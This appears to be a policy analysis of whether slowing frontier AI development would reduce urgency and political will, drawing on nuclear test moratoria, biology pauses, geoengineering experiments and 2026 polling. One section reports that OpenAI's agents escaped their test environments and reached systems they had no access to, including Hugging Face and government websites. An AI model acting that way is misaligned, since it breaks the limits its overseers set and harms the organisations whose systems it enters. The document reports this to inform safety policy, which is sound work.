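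Grace expects that more of the public at home would become active if they saw institutions stop AI progress for a while. In her view, people largely dislike AI but feel powerless because they think technological progress is unstoppable.

These predictions are plausible for the first weeks of a slowdown, when it is news, but by the eighteenth month it will no longer be news that a company still hasn't started a training run. The signal also depends on how much revenue the company gives up. Giving up a lot shows that it takes the danger seriously, whereas giving up little may mostly reassure people that someone is handling it. Karnofsky would welcome a moratorium that had broad public support and was meant to last until there was a convincing way to limit the risks, but he would oppose one that relied on executive orders, was patchily enforced and had a good chance of being reversed by the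 next administration.

### Whether people would prepare less each month

Salaried safety staff keep working when media attention fades. A slowdown can also bring them more colleagues, as it did at Anthropic, and more chips for their experiments. Researchers' monthly effort could therefore rise even as urgency falls.

The Longterm Wiki warns that safety researchers may leave organisations that pause. Some might leave if they wanted to study the newest models or if their organisation ran short of money. There is little data on how the size or output of safety teams changes during a slowdown, so the evidence for both this worry and the more hopeful view is mostly a few recent cases.

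Salaries also keep people working on safety only for a time. Managers and funders set new budgets every year or so, and an employer that has stopped worrying can move people back to building products. Most safety work would continue through a two-month slowdown even if urgency fell, but it would last through a two-year slowdown only if managers and funders decided at least once to keep paying for it.

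Political work is less protected from a loss of urgency. Officials at a safety institute also have salaries, but only legislators can pass laws, and they have no duty to stay interested in AI. The third premise is therefore more convincing when applied to policymakers than to researchers.

People can also do better work when they are less rushed. Karnofsky expects that adequate information security could take years to build, and he cannot say when the breakthroughs that alignment needs will come. Greater alarm would bring in more people, but doubling the staff wouldn't halve the time needed, because many of these tasks have to be done in sequence. A team has to finish an experiment before it can design the next one, and a regulator has to exist before it can hire inspectors.

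Governments in particular may gain more from the extra months a slowdown would give them than they would lose from reduced urgency. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Few legislatures can pass and apply a complicated law in much less time than that, however worried their members are.

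The advantage of haste is that deadlines make people finish things. Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development resumes automatically, whereas a moratorium lasts until society finds a compelling case for ending it. A moratorium may be safer, but it removes the date by which everyone has to be ready. Regulators could instead set deadlines for particular tasks, such as testing a verification method or securing model weights.

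### When added time outweighs lost effort

A simple calculation shows how much effort would have to fall before a slowdown did harm. Suppose preparation equals average monthly effort multiplied by the number of months. The figures are only illustrative.

Suppose dangerous capabilities would arrive in 12 months without a slowdown. If we count each month's effort as 1, total preparation is 12. A slowdown then doubles the time to 24 months, which is roughly the effect that Larsen and Dean expect from a strict cap on R&D compute. The slowdown increases total preparation only if average effort stays above 50 per cent of its original level. At 70 per cent, the total is 24 × 0.7 = 16.8. At 40 per cent, it is 9.6, which is less than without the slowdown.

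Effort would have to fall quite a lot to average 50 per cent of its full level. If it started at full level and declined steadily, it would have to reach zero by the last day. If it instead halved at regular intervals, it would have to halve about every ten months.

Suppose instead that half of all effort does not depend on urgency, because it comes from people with secure salaries and fixed tasks. If the other half falls to 70 per cent, average effort is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and total preparation is 20.4. If it falls to 40 per cent, the total is 16.8, which is still a clear gain, whereas the same fall would make the slowdown harmful if all effort depended on urgency. Even if the urgency-dependent half disappeared entirely, the total would be 12, the same as without a slowdown.

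In general, if a slowdown extends the time from T₀ to T₁ months, it pays as long as average effort stays above T₀/T₁. If a share f of the effort is fixed, the rest has to stay above (T₀/T₁ − f)/(1 − f) of its former level. Shorter slowdowns leave less room for effort to fall:

| Time added to 12 months | Break-even level of average effort | Break-even level of the urgency-dependent half, if the other half is fixed |
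|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 days | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| 4 months | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 67% | 33% |
| 12 months | 50% | 0% |

The first row matches Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's postponed training run, and the second is close to Gould and Bostock's estimate for a 60-day waiting period. A delay of two or three days would by itself hardly give urgency time to fade. But if legislators took the announcement as proof that the industry was controlling its own pace, a fall in effort of less than 1 per cent would cancel the time gained. Slowdowns that sound substantial but gain very little time are the most likely to do harm in this way.

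A defender of the argument could reply that effort would have risen without a slowdown, as models became more impressive and more frightening. Suppose it would have climbed steadily from 1 to 2 over the 12 months. Total preparation would have been 18, while a slowdown during which effort stayed at 1 would still give 24. Effort would have had to triple by the end of the year for the totals to be equal. That is possible, since governments can mobilise enormous resources once they recognise a threat. Carlsmith cites the Allies' mobilisation of 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War. But much of the extra effort would come too late for work that has to be done in sequence.

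### What the calculation leaves out

Effort multiplied by time is a better measure of what research can achieve than of what politics can. Two researchers who work half as hard for twice as long may learn about as much. But a bill that 40 per cent of legislators support for two years does not pass, while one that 60 per cent support for a week might. If a slowdown keeps support just below a majority, the added months help little. Advocates who worry about this could try to pass laws and set up agencies while attention is high, because, as Downs observed, laws and agencies tend to outlast that attention.

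The sum also gives every month equal value. Carlsmith expects the first few years of delay to improve safety the most, because alignment researchers would start with the easiest gains, though months spent with stronger models may be more valuable.

The argument also treats all effort as preparation. Some of what people do out of urgency, such as rushing to beat a rival, makes matters worse, but the argument would count a reduction in this effort as a loss. It leaves out companies and countries that do not slow down, whose progress could use up the months gained.

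Finally, waiting does harm even when preparation increases. Carlsmith makes a separate calculation for an ideal slowdown, using a death rate of 0.75 per cent a year and a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. He finds that even if safe superintelligence would remove both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size would be quite easy to achieve for at least some years. If effort fell so far that alignment research nearly stopped, a slowdown could fail to achieve even that.

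## What has raised and lowered urgency in practice

No large slowdown of frontier AI has happened yet, so nobody has seen whether one would reduce urgency. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 was short, and Anthropic announced its delayed training run only at the end of November. The evidence is therefore indirect. Governments and scientists have restrained other dangerous work, sometimes for years. Researchers have tested whether people do less about climate change after hearing about a stopgap. Attention to AI has risen and fallen since 2023, though never because of a slowdown.

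The historical cases are mainly evidence about one step of the four-premise argument, the claim that people prepare less each month during a slowdown. If that claim is right, people should have worked less on the danger while each restraint lasted.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October while diplomats negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union accepted, and according to the Arms Control Association, the two countries and Britain held no full-scale tests for nearly three years. The negotiations soon stalled over inspections.

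Public concern stayed high throughout. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 64 per cent of Americans in 1959 named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. Late that year, 77 per cent wanted the moratorium to continue. Students founded a national peace union in 1959, and in May 1960 SANE, the main American group against testing, drew thousands to a rally in Madison Square Garden. Diplomats held 353 negotiating sessions in about three years. The National Security Archive, which has published declassified papers from the talks, lists world public opinion among the concerns that drove the American position.

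One likely reason is that events kept reminding people of the danger. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of earlier tests, began to show up in wheat and milk. In 1961 the superpowers confronted each other over Berlin, and President Kennedy urged Americans on television to support a national shelter programme. The moratorium was also temporary, so campaigners still had a reason to defend it.

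Kennedy thought the weapons scientists were the ones who lost focus. After months of secret preparation, the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 with a series of more than 40 explosions. In a March 1962 address, published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy ruled out another moratorium without inspections. He argued that top scientists will not keep concentrating on an experiment that may never take place, and that large laboratories cannot stay fully alert while they wait for another country to break an agreement.

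He may have overstated this. Time's *The Atom* reported that American laboratories had developed some 30 nuclear weapons during the moratorium and were anxious to test them. In January 1963, Kennedy himself postponed underground tests in Nevada to help the negotiations. In his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963), he said that the United States was staying ready to resume testing at any time, and he again refused an indefinite moratorium.

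Accounts also differ on how hard the laboratories pushed to resume nuclear testing. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* describes strong pressure from weapons establishments, whereas Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found no evidence in the British archives of strong lobbying by soldiers or atomic scientists.

Kennedy's complaint was about readiness to resume the paused work, not about efforts to reduce the danger. In an AI slowdown, the counterparts of his weapons scientists would be capabilities researchers. A government worried about a rival would mind if they lost focus, but safety work would suffer only where safety researchers were also waiting for a new model to study.

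### The test ban of 1963

The best historical evidence that restraint can reduce urgency is the aftermath of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September, and the following spring the Student Peace Union attracted only 25 delegates to its convention and disbanded. American magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. By 1965 the share of Americans who named war as the most urgent problem had fallen from 64 to 16 per cent.

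Boyer gives several reasons. The treaty and later agreements looked like progress. Once tests moved underground, fallout and mushroom clouds disappeared from the news. Enthusiasm for nuclear power made atomic energy seem less threatening. Nuclear strategy became too technical for most people to follow, and the theory that the weapons would deter their own use was comforting. Then the Vietnam War drew attention away from nuclear weapons. In a 1969 Gallup poll about the country's most important problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent the danger of nuclear war. Boyer later said in Studio C Chicago's *Paul Boyer* that the treaties gave millions of Americans the sense that the issue was "under control".

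It is hard to say how much of the decline the treaty caused. The two polls are six years apart, and relations between the superpowers improved after the Cuban missile crisis, which Boyer accepts gave people some reason to be less afraid. Vietnam would have drawn activists away in any case, but the student union collapsed almost a year before the war's major escalation in February 1965, which suggests Vietnam was not the whole explanation. Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023) also links the decline in popular pressure to the end of public worry about fallout.

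The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did little to slow weapons development. The United States held more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The earlier count is low partly because it includes the whole testing moratorium, but underground tests clearly remained useful to weapons designers. The physicist Bernard Feld called the treaty an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster". People stopped worrying while the dangerous work continued out of sight. The closest equivalent in AI is delaying a model's release, which could reassure the public while development continues inside the lab.

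Governments kept working on the problem, concluding the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the first agreements to limit strategic arms in 1972. Boyer is unimpressed by these because both sides went on building more sophisticated weapons. Plausibly, officials kept negotiating without public pressure but had less reason to attempt anything difficult. Meyer, who studies protest movements, notes that an issue's visibility is not necessarily related to its urgency, and that committed activists have at times brought nuclear weapons back to public attention.

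American military leaders had worried about complacency from the start, though of another kind. As Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, recounts, the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that the treaty would cause "euphoria" and lead the country to let down its guard against the Soviet Union. They supported it only on four conditions, which became known as safeguards:

- an aggressive programme of underground tests
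- modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

Kennedy promised Senate leaders he would meet these conditions, which helped win the vote 80 to 19. The test programme and the laboratories lasted for decades. The third safeguard, staying ready for atmospheric tests, was weaker because it cost money and underground tests made atmospheric ones less necessary. In 1976 President Ford reduced the requirement to a "basic capability", and in 1993 Congress barred all spending on it.

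The safeguards kept weapons scientists at work whatever the public felt. Only the fourth also helped arms control, and nothing similar protected the effort to ban underground tests. A treaty banning all nuclear explosions did not open for signature until 1996, and the Senate rejected it three years later. Supporters of an AI slowdown could use the same method for the opposite purpose, by having the law or agreement that slows capabilities also require minimum levels of safety staff, compute for safety research and funding for evaluators.

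### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974, a committee of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The committee feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. The request had no legal force, but biologists generally respected it.

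Work on the danger increased during this moratorium. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American biomedical research, set up an advisory committee within months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety precautions matched to the likely risk of each experiment. The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines by June 1976. Meanwhile, biologists developed a weakened strain of bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

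Pausing their experiments gave these scientists a strong reason to hurry, because they couldn't resume until they had agreed on rules. An AI slowdown could do the same for companies if they had to achieve specified safety results before resuming, but if it ended on a fixed date, they could resume just by waiting.

The field was also much easier to restrain than frontier AI because it was small, had little commercial money in it, and depended on a funder that could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules. Concern continued after the moratorium ended. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a citizens' board studied the risks. Congress considered several bills but passed none. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s, as scientists learned more and the feared accidents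 did not happen.

The second pause came more slowly. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to transmit. Scientists had argued about such experiments since 2011, when two teams made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. A series of accidents at the government's own laboratories in the summer of 2014 prompted it to act, although none involved gain-of-function research. In one of them, dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax.

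Officials used the time for a study of risks and benefits, public meetings and recommendations from a biosecurity advisory board, which delivered its final report in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. That December, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review procedure and the NIH lifted the pause, 38 months after it began.

Work therefore continued, but slowly and with a modest result. The procedure covered only research the department was considering funding, and only a handful of projects went through it in its first years. The government announced a broader policy in 2024, after Covid-19 had made the possible laboratory origin of pandemics a political issue. The officials who wrote the rules in 2014–17 lost nothing when the work took longer, unlike the biologists of 1974, who were writing rules for their own experiments. Legislators would be in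 the same position as those officials during an AI slowdown, so the slow progress of this pause is a better guide to what they would do than the success at Asilomar.

### Experiments with a climate stopgap

The historical cases cannot show what would have happened without restraint, but experiments can compare two randomly chosen groups. The most closely related experiments are about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Like a slowdown, this would temporarily reduce a danger without removing its cause. Critics fear that people who hear about it will put less effort into cutting emissions.

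Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, tested whether people who learn about aerosol injection do less to reduce emissions themselves. In March and April 2015, they gave 658 Germans €10 each, which they could keep or spend on carbon offsets at €1 apiece. Participants who had read about climate change bought 4.0 offsets on average, those who had also read about aerosol injection bought 4.6, and those who had read a longer text about climate change alone bought 4.2. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as education and a sense of moral obligation, the group that had read about aerosol injection bought about 0.8 more offsets than the first group.

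People who thought geoengineering would work didn't buy fewer offsets either. Of those who had read about geoengineering, 42 per cent said they had become more alarmed about climate change and 3 per cent said they had become less alarmed. This suggests that people can take a drastic remedy as a warning. But participants whose alarm had not changed also bought more offsets, so increased alarm does not explain the whole effect. The researchers suspect that many of these participants wanted to make geoengineering unnecessary.

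The result deserves some caution, because the analysis excluded almost half of the 1,262 people who completed the experiment, mostly for finishing too quickly or answering "don't know". However, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) found something similar in the United States. In their study, *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, people who had read about solar geoengineering were significantly more likely to support a national carbon tax.

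Other experiments point the other way. *Framing of geoengineering affects support for climate change mitigation* (Raimi et al., 2019) found that Americans worried less and supported cutting emissions less after reading about geoengineering as a major solution. Describing it as a disaster also reduced support for cutting emissions, but describing it as a small part of a larger strategy did not.

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, studied a cheap and painless measure, a rule that signs households up for green electricity unless they opt out. In six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, having such a rule as an option made participants less willing to support a carbon tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the rule would achieve.

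Anthropic's postponed training run resembles the green electricity rule more than geoengineering, since it sounds reassuring rather than frightening. If the comparison holds, hearing that the run was postponed by six weeks may make legislators less willing to act. Also telling them that this delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days may prevent that effect. None of these experiments followed people for long, though, and a slowdown could last for years. Merk and colleagues also stress that their result does not show how policymakers or interest groups would react.

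### Attention to AI before the summer of 2026

Attention to AI rose quickly in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI grew from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. By November the US president had signed an executive order on AI, and 28 countries had attended an AI safety summit in Britain.

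Concern then levelled off while AI kept improving. Pew's figure was 51 per cent in 2024, 50 per cent in 2025 and again 52 per cent in the survey cited in Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). Between GPT-4 and early 2025 alone, METR's estimate of the length of tasks the best models could complete grew from about five minutes of human work to about an hour. If public concern depended mainly on how fast AI improved, it should have risen a great deal in those years.

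Policymakers began paying less attention to safety in early 2025. In January, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. At the Paris AI summit in February, Vice President JD Vance spoke about AI's opportunities instead of its safety, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. In the same weeks, a strong and cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Washington, mostly because of the fear of losing to China. Political urgency about safety faded even though AI development had not slowed, as Downs's theory of public attention would predict, and DeepSeek's visible advance made politicians keener to race.

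Resignations had a smaller effect. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team, left the company in May 2024, and Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Journalists and several senators questioned OpenAI about its safety practices. But California's governor vetoed the most ambitious state bill on AI safety that September, and Congress passed no comparable law.

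### The incidents of 2026

Inside the companies, the speed of progress mattered more. People who measure progress every day can be alarmed by a trend, without the event that most others need. Anthropic's June call for the option of a pause and the July petition were both based on AI's growing role in AI research, and Anthropic made its call before the public knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

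There were many incidents over the summer. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists several cases in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments or reached systems they should not have accessed, including government websites in the United States and Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. Amodei wrote that similar, less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to them, though he thought it was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

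The attack quickly affected people who were already paying attention. In August, as details emerged, thezvi wrote that he was not yet convinced that companies should stop capabilities research on their own, but was much less confident in that position than two weeks earlier. In those two weeks he had learned how poorly OpenAI had supervised its agents, while AI had not become much more capable. He also quoted the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who concluded that it was no longer rational for anyone at a frontier laboratory to work on capabilities.

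Senator Bernie Sanders also wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause, and threatened action in the Senate if they refused. He cited the attack and the first use of AI to create new viruses, and reminded each company of its earlier promises. Anthropic, for example, had committed in 2023 to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. Such promises attracted little notice when the companies made them, but they gave Sanders something specific to demand once an incident had drawn attention.

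Despite the incidents, President Trump opposed slowing down because he feared that China would gain an advantage, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in October in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

### What the polls show

Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast well before the incidents. Three early measurements of this view come from Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults taken after the incidents by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, the University of Chicago's research institute.

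| Date in 2026 | Source | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News (registered voters) | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | not given | 2% |
| 24–28 September | Labow | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The September figure is almost the same as February's, despite a summer of faster progress and alarming news. But comparisons across pollsters are rough. Fox News asked about the use of AI and AP-NORC about its development, while Pew let people answer "not sure", which 16 per cent did. Even YouGov's own results varied between its poll of 9–11 May and a similar question it asked from 29 May to 1 June. In the later poll, 71 per cent of Democrats, 66 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly, so the overall share must have been lower than before.

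A stable total could also hide opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans. In September, 76 per cent of Democrats but only 54 per cent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. That gap is much wider than in YouGov's late May poll. Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have helped widen it, though some of the difference could come from the change of pollster.

Surveys that ask about risk or compare answers over time do suggest growing worry. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported in September that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks very serious. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reported in December that more Americans worried that AI was moving too fast. Because Pew can compare its own surveys, its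 finding is better evidence that worry rose than the table is that worry stayed stable. But the incidents and the acceleration came in the same months, so we can't tell from any poll which of them caused the rise.

People also worry about different things. Park found that young adults were driving a rise in concern about the environment and education. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported opposition to more data centers in October. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Respondents can express this broad support for action without giving anything up, so it reveals little about how much revenue, growth or convenience they would sacrifice.

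American opinion of AI is also unusually negative. Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it surveyed (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). A slowdown that needs support from many governments cannot rely on American worries.

### If incidents continue, and if they stop

This evidence suggests that specialists respond to both the speed of progress and particular events, while the public and most politicians respond mainly to events and to products they can use. If so, a slowdown would reduce political urgency more by changing what people see go wrong than through the slower pace.

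Urgency might fade even if today's models kept causing incidents, because the hundredth notice about a misbehaving agent will probably alarm people less than the first, unless the damage grows. In 1970, two sociologists showed students a film about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and found them more opposed to nuclear war immediately afterwards, but Boyer doubts that the effect lasted.

If incidents stopped because developers had learned to align and supervise their models, some loss of urgency would be justified. Urgency could still fall too far, since methods that work on current models may fail on stronger ones. It would be worse if incidents only became harder to see, as nuclear tests did after 1963. Companies might keep their strongest models for internal research, where agents could misbehave without affecting anyone else's systems, and outsiders could not tell this from real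 improvement. Requiring companies to report serious incidents publicly would help prevent that, provided the requirement covered unreleased models.

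## Whether slowing early uses up the will to slow later

People who stayed alarmed throughout a first slowdown might still refuse to support a second. Political will is the readiness of governments and companies to accept the losses a slowdown brings, such as lower revenue and delayed medical advances. A slowdown in 2027 might use up much of that readiness before models reach their most dangerous stage. It might also make governments and companies more willing to slow down again, by giving regulators practice and showing voters that AI development can be slowed.

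In *The Pacing Problem Is Structural*, Diallo (2026) traces the timing problem to David Collingridge, a British scholar who wrote in 1980 that nobody can predict a new technology's effects well enough to justify controlling it early. By the time the effects are clear, control is difficult and expensive because so much depends on the technology. A United Nations scientific panel on AI calls this the "evidence dilemma".

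### How an early slowdown could use up will

An early slowdown requires sacrifices before most people can see the danger. If no disaster follows, supporters will say the slowdown worked, opponents will say there was never anything to fear, and voters will have no easy way to tell who is right. Those who called for the slowdown may then seem to have "cried wolf", as Karnofsky feared, and find fewer allies when they ask again.

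A badly run slowdown could do more damage than an early one. Carlsmith worries that poorly calibrated or executed restraint could cause a backlash, or split opinion along party lines, without making anyone safer. The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks a pause appeals only to the radical wings of both American parties, according to *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a reply to one of his essays. If he is right, a pause might win approval in a moment of unusual alarm and then have few defenders in the political centre.

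Leicht also thinks a pause would risk losing favourable conditions. At present there is little unused compute, several companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control the supply chain for chips. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. The reply is that he treats a pause as if chance alone would decide the conditions that follow. Governments could use a pause to protect some of these conditions, which could also disappear without one.

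The Covid-19 pandemic shows that governments can gain experience with emergency measures while the will to use them again shrinks. Governments learned much about testing and about developing vaccines quickly, but many American states later limited their health officials' emergency powers. Lockdowns disrupted almost everyone's life, however, whereas a pause in AI development would leave people with the products they already use. The backlash would therefore probably come mainly from companies, investors and those who were counting on the next models.

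### How an early slowdown could build will

A first slowdown gives people practice. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly because the company will learn which uses of a new model are hard to classify and how staff try to get round the rule. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whom thezvi quotes, would use slower progress partly to build up independent auditors and let them practise oversight many times.

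*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes how a single company could start a pause on its own. The company would stop frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities experiments, and move staff to alignment and products. It would first define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, then adapt the definition over time so that other companies and governments could join. If nobody did, it would resume training. Such a pause risks less political will than a permanent promise because the company can end it without breaking its word.

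Precedents can last for decades. In 2015 Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 request to postpone recombinant DNA experiments, joined other scientists in urging colleagues not to attempt heritable changes to the human genome. The nuclear test moratorium had a more mixed effect. Kennedy refused to repeat it without inspections, yet less than two years after it collapsed, the same three governments signed a partial ban that each could largely check from outside the others' territory. The failure had made them unwilling to repeat the old arrangement, but they were still willing to agree to a better one.

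An early, moderate slowdown could also spare companies a harsher one. Leicht expects American politicians to try to slow AI at some point, with or without a Chinese deal. If nobody has worked out a good method by then, he thinks politicians will shut down a laboratory or two, ban new models, or summon the chief executives and forbid recursive self-improvement. He therefore thinks even people who want fast progress could support pacing.

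Governments can build much of what a slowdown would require without slowing anything. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. Carlsmith calls creating the option to slow down "building the brakes", and employees asked for much the same in their July petition. This preparation uses up little political will, but nobody will learn whether the measures work until someone uses them.

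Lifland and colleagues think the US government could make American companies slow down today with almost no preparation, so a lack of tools and procedures is not the main obstacle to a crude slowdown. They think preparation would still make the slowdown more effective and reduce its drawbacks.

### What researchers can learn from weaker models

Alignment researchers may get more out of a later slowdown, apart from any effect on political will. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. Researchers make progress by trying a method, seeing how a model misbehaves and correcting it. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing like a general system to test and spent much of their time on theory that Belrose considers of little use for modern models. She expected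 a pause to bring back a similar period.

Amodei agrees that the models of 2023 could teach researchers too little to justify a pause, but he describes current ones as "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Karnofsky had already written in 2023, in *We're Not Ready*, that researchers could learn a huge amount from the best models of the day. So experts disagree even about whether the useful stage had begun by then.

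If researchers learn more from each generation of models than from the one before, a month of delay is worth more later. Stronger models can also do more of the alignment research. Carlsmith considers this very important because human researchers are scarce and slow, but points out that AIs doing this research would need time too.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a formal case for slowing late. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and would have about 1,400 if a safe superintelligence cured ageing and disease. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy whenever the chance that it would kill everyone was below 97 per cent, because (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is roughly 40.

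Waiting can improve on both choices, but under Bostrom's assumptions about 2.5 per cent of people die each year in the meantime. If launching now carries a 20 per cent risk, waiting another year raises life expectancy only if it lowers that risk by at least about 2 percentage points. Bostrom finds that long waits make sense mainly when the risk is high and safety research progresses moderately slowly. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting usually gains little.

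Bostrom separates the time before anyone has a sufficiently capable system from the time between building it and fully deploying it. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* explains that he expects a burst of safety progress early in the second period, when researchers can finally study the real system, followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving fast at first and then pausing for perhaps weeks or months.

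The calculation counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom has argued elsewhere that very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they reduce existential risk. He also warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

The research argument could also justify waiting indefinitely, because the next model will always teach researchers something new. Amodei's description of current models as an almost endless gold mine is a better argument for slowing now than for waiting. If he is right, researchers are short of time to study the models they already have, and a stronger model next spring would not give them more time.

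### The danger of waiting too long

A plan to slow down later works only if someone recognises the right moment and can act quickly. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, also quoted by thezvi, expects that once companies fully automate AI research, an advance like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 will take a day at most instead of three to six months. That forecast is extreme, but if it were even roughly right, a government that took a month to impose a slowdown would start about 30 such advances too late.

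A late start also leaves little time to negotiate. Diplomats negotiated over nuclear testing for about three years before the moratorium collapsed, and no country would want to discuss inspections for that long while its rivals approach superintelligence. A government that thinks the others are desperate for a deal could hold out for better terms.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about stopping AI unnecessarily. She believes the harm from overregulation is minuscule compared with the harm from doing too little, and that development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares the fear of never restarting to that of a burning man who won't let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again.

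Grace is right that a year's unnecessary delay is much less serious than losing control of AI. But this does not settle when to slow down, because an early mistake might do more harm than the delay itself. An excessive slowdown in 2027, for example, could discredit the next attempt and leave people unwilling to slow down enough in 2029.

### Karnofsky, the AI Futures Project and Amodei

In 2023 Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, between 10 and 90 per cent if transformative AI came soon. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted a global pause on making general AI models more capable, building more of the chips most useful for training them, and developing new algorithms that could make them significantly more capable. Developers would take a further step only when its catastrophic risk was negligible, and then pause again. He thought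 this cycle could last for decades.

He was much less certain about the pauses that governments might really adopt. He leaned towards a lasting moratorium from Congress with broad public support, and would have accepted one even if enforcement was weak at first and nothing limited chips or algorithms. He leaned against an executive order that the next president would probably cancel. In effect, he guessed that a serious moratorium would build the will to slow AI later, even if it had gaps, and that a half-hearted one would waste that will.

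Karnofsky also favoured agreeing in advance on the conditions for a pause. People who think the danger is remote can accept such an agreement because they don't expect the conditions to be met. He acknowledged that governments might mistake companies' own policies for sufficient protection. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

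OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 gave some idea of how much these promises achieve. The company had said in 2025 that if a model reached a "critical" threshold, it would halt development until strong safeguards were in place. In August it invoked that threshold for Astra. According to thezvi, it locked the model down and took extra precautions, but was not interested in an extended pause. The promise led to a quick response, but a much smaller one than Senator Sanders demanded.

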